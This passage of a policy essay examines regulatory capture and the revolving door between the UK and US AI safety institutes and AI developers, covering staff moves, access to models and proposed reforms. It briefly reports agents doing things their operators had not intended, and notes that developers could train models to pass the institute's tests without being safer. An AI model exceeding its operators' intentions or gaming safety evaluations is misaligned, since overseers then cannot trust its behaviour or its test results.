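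Neither institute appears to publish how many of its staff came from AI developers or how many leave for them. Irving and Leung are a tiny and unusually senior sample of the UK institute's technical staff. The risk also extends to less senior staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (a newer spelling of CAISI) describes the body as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems, so many of its staff will meet possible future employers in their ordinary work.

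A list of well-known names could overstate or understate movement between the institutes and AI companies. Suppose 30 testers left an institute in one year, three for AI developers and 27 for universities, charities and other parts of government. If the three were senior, the press would probably report their moves and ignore the rest, making moves to developers seem more common than they were. If the three were junior, their moves could go unreported, even if one of them had spent the previous month testing her new employer's model.

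## Do industry ties bring needed expertise or lead to capture?

The disagreement over these moves is partly about which risk to a testing body is greater. It could hire people who know too little to find a model's dangers, or it could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

### The case for hiring from industry

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated corporate network, and the model fails. The model may be incapable of it, or the tester may have given it poor tools, bad instructions or too little time. Someone who has spent years training such models is more likely to know which. An inexperienced tester will tend to err in the developer's favour by reporting that a dangerous model is harmless, so a lack of expertise can do the same damage as bias.

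The UK institute used experience as its main measure of progress in its early months. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the team's combined frontier AI experience had risen from 150 to 168 years between November 2023 and January 2024. He also announced the appointment of Geoffrey Irving and recalled that a potential recruit had doubted the Taskforce would ever attract someone like him.

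A measure like that favours people from industry, since a bright graduate adds almost nothing to it. But AI developers are not the only source of senior staff. The other two research directors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were academics, although Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a start-up.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving said that safety research was progressing too slowly and that market forces pushed companies to put speed before caution. He thought technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people than safety work inside companies, and all but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. He had also been uneasy about safety work at developers because it can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. His piece was written for recruitment, so it was bound to be positive about the institute, but someone who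 leaves a developer for these reasons does not seem easy to capture.

Government also pays much less than AI companies. The institute's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. In the same year, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the institute with attracting top technical people to government despite its lower salaries. The pay gap probably puts off people who mainly want money, but it also gives those who join a reason to leave.

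### How capture could happen

Testers have a lot of discretion, and one who wants to please a past or future employer could use it in the company's favor. She could stop after two days when a third day might have broken the company's safeguards, or describe a serious flaw as moderate. She would not have to lie, and her manager might never notice. A former employee might also trust her old colleagues' description of a safeguard without checking it.

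Testers who leave for an AI company know its competitors' secrets and how the institute's own tests work. The company could use what they know about the tests to train a model that passes them without being any safer.

A shared outlook is harder to detect because the person who holds it is sincere. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would have wanted to do was better suited to AI developers. He later called this "a bad take" and attributed it, uncharitably, to his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks that culture and some groupthink keep companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. Working outside a developer apparently changed his mind, which selling shares or waiting a year between jobs would not have done.

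Separately, some critics say the recruits agree too much about which AI risks matter. This was part of the complaint about effective altruism at the Taskforce and the US institute. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) criticized government policy more broadly. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term security and societal risks. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe helps the largest developers, because it makes their products sound powerful and encourages rules that small rivals can't afford.

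The UK institute has, however, worked on much more than catastrophic risks. Hogarth's 2024 report listed misuse and societal impacts among the institute's testing subjects, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Ministers also set limits on its work. The government announced when it renamed the institute in 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

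Fear of catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with industry capture, since it leads people like Irving and Paul Christiano to say that developers are not doing enough. A team that agrees about priorities can still overlook other harms, whether or not any company benefits. That is a good reason to hire people with different backgrounds, but conflict-of-interest rules are the wrong way to address the problem.

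### Patent examiners, credit analysts and securities lawyers

Researchers have measured the effects of the revolving door in other fields. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom leave to join firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to firms that later hired them than to others, and much of this leniency extended to prospective employers. The agency issued lower-quality patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

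An individual AI tester has less room to do favours than a patent examiner. Examiners make many separate decisions, and each grant is valuable to the applicant, whereas AI testers usually work in teams on a small number of models and do not grant anything. Examiners' leniency towards possible employers is the more worrying result for AI, because a tester could hope to work for any of the few frontier developers, and the American rule on job negotiations does not apply to someone who only hopes for a job.

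*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings of companies they later joined with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, on average by less than one step on the rating scale. The researchers found no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

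This is probably the closest parallel to AI testing. Investors act on a rating agency's opinion, much as ministers and customers may act on a test result, even though the agency does not regulate the companies it rates. The study also shows how small a favour can be. Outsiders would struggle to spot a similarly small favour in an AI test, which has no standard scale and often no second tester to compare with.

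By contrast, the third study, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015), found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had generally been tougher if they later joined private law firms. This suggests that they were showing future employers how good they were. The study followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and measured toughness by outcomes such as the damages collected and whether the case named the chief executive. It also found some evidence of leniency, particularly among lawyers based in Washington.

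AI testers may have a similar reason to be tough. Developers pay people to attack their models before release, so a tester who breaks a model's safeguards has shown a skill they hire for. This incentive is strongest for flaws that the tester can demonstrate and the company can fix. It is weaker for an official deciding whether to advise ministers to delay a launch, because few companies would hire someone for that skill.

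Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of AI testers. The nearest work is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), in which Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. They worried mainly about missing regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Hiring officials was not among the six most common answers.

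These are expert opinions from when the US institute was new, and they cover AI policy in general. They can't show how often capture happens. But they are a reason not to treat job moves as the main route for industry influence just because such moves are the easiest to see.

### What the institutes have published

The UK institute has published findings unfavourable to AI developers. It said in a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations". There was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told MPs that the letter also said companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today’s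 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also listed the institute, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that had reported their own AI agents doing things their operators had not intended.

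This is evidence against the institute being a mouthpiece for industry. However, these warnings are about the whole field. They don't drive customers away from one developer or give another an advantage, and Anthropic and OpenAI staff often say similar things. A captured institute could still publish them, but it would be much less likely to announce that a named company's new model was unsafe to release when the company disagreed.

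The institute mostly shares its criticism of individual models with companies in private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Narayan told Computer Weekly that it works directly with developers to find and fix such problems before wide use. This is sensible, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Kahn (2026) noted in *A troubling rogue AI incident* that companies often publish the institute's findings in the technical reports for their models. In those cases, the company under test also has a say in how the public learns the result.

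### Dependence on access

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and in early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Ross Kelly's account of the Politico story, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model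 that comes out". Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but by then the models were already public.

There is no sign that either company was punishing the institute for a critical report. If Politico was right, the pressure came from the American government. The episode does little to show that industry has captured the institute, but it is good evidence that the institute can lose its main source of information through no fault of its own. Knowing this, its leaders might hesitate to publish something that a developer or the White House would resent.

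An institute's dependence on an AI company's goodwill could do more harm than the conflicts of individual staff. A tester with shares in OpenAI can stay out of OpenAI tests while a colleague takes over. But if the whole institute needs OpenAI's goodwill, everyone there shares the conflict, including people who have never worked in industry, and neither recusal nor selling shares removes it.

Developers have reasons to keep cooperating. The institute finds flaws for them at public expense, and a company can point to the institute's tests as a sign of responsibility. A company that withdrew alone would look as if it had something to hide. This deterrent is weaker when several companies hold back together, as they reportedly did in September. A company can also cooperate less without withdrawing, for instance by offering a shorter test period or less information about how its safeguards work.

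Industry ties are also more valuable because companies share their models voluntarily. A research director who used to work at DeepMind may find it easier to persuade the company to share a model, and the institute has a research partnership with DeepMind. If access depends on trust between former colleagues, strict hiring rules could reduce the institute's access as well as its expertise.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described an earlier government plan for a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more separate from ministers, but Britain still has no such law.

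The latest call for one is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee said that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made the institute's work possible, and that the government should protect and strengthen both. But cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over access, of independent checks on safety claims and of power to halt deployment.

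A British law would have limits. As the committee acknowledged, companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there later. If the White House then asked the company to hold a model back, the company could not satisfy both governments and would probably comply with its own.

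### What reform would cost in recruitment

A longer cooling-off period could deter the people the institutes most need. A researcher who expects to return to industry may not join if she would have to go a year without pay before she could do so. The government could pay people while they wait. If ten testers left each year on salaries of £120,000, paying each for a year would cost £1.2 million, a little under 2 per cent of the UK institute's £66 million budget. That seems affordable, although the delay would still deter some people. A short paid wait for those who had seen competitors' secrets would deter fewer people than a long ban for everyone.

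**Published registers for senior technical staff** would probably have the fewest drawbacks. Some candidates would dislike revealing their investments, but a register could name the companies and give only broad ranges for the amounts. The need extends beyond scientists. Henry de Zoete, whom the UK institute appointed director in August 2026, has been a start-up entrepreneur and angel investor, according to Kahn. A register would let outsiders see whether he has any investments related to the institute's work. It would also help honest staff, who currently have no easy way to show that they have sold their shares.

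Higher pay would help recruitment and make it easier for staff to turn down a developer's offer. An extra £100,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff would cost £10 million, about 15 per cent of the budget, before pension and tax costs. Their pay still wouldn't match the top salaries at AI developers, which also offer shares, but it might be enough for someone who wants to stay and has a mortgage to pay. Ministers would also have to defend paying some testers more than the officials who run departments.

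Legal powers to access developers' models might attract recruits, because testers want to work on the newest ones. But company engineers who now help testers informally might start sending only what the law requires, after a lawyer has read it. The institute could also impose stricter rules on its staff more easily, since it would depend less on their friendships with people at developers. This is a good reason to deal with access before imposing long waiting periods.

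Training people outside industry would most directly reduce reliance on developers, but it would take years. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. Irving now thinks research outside companies can achieve far more than he used to believe.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a British industry of private firms that test AI systems. Those firms could train many new testers. But if developers choose and pay the firms, the firms will have much the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies, and testers who leave them for government might still be in the habit of pleasing developers. Universities have less of this conflict, though they also take money from AI companies. Unless government pay improves, developers will hire many of the new testers as soon as they become skilled.
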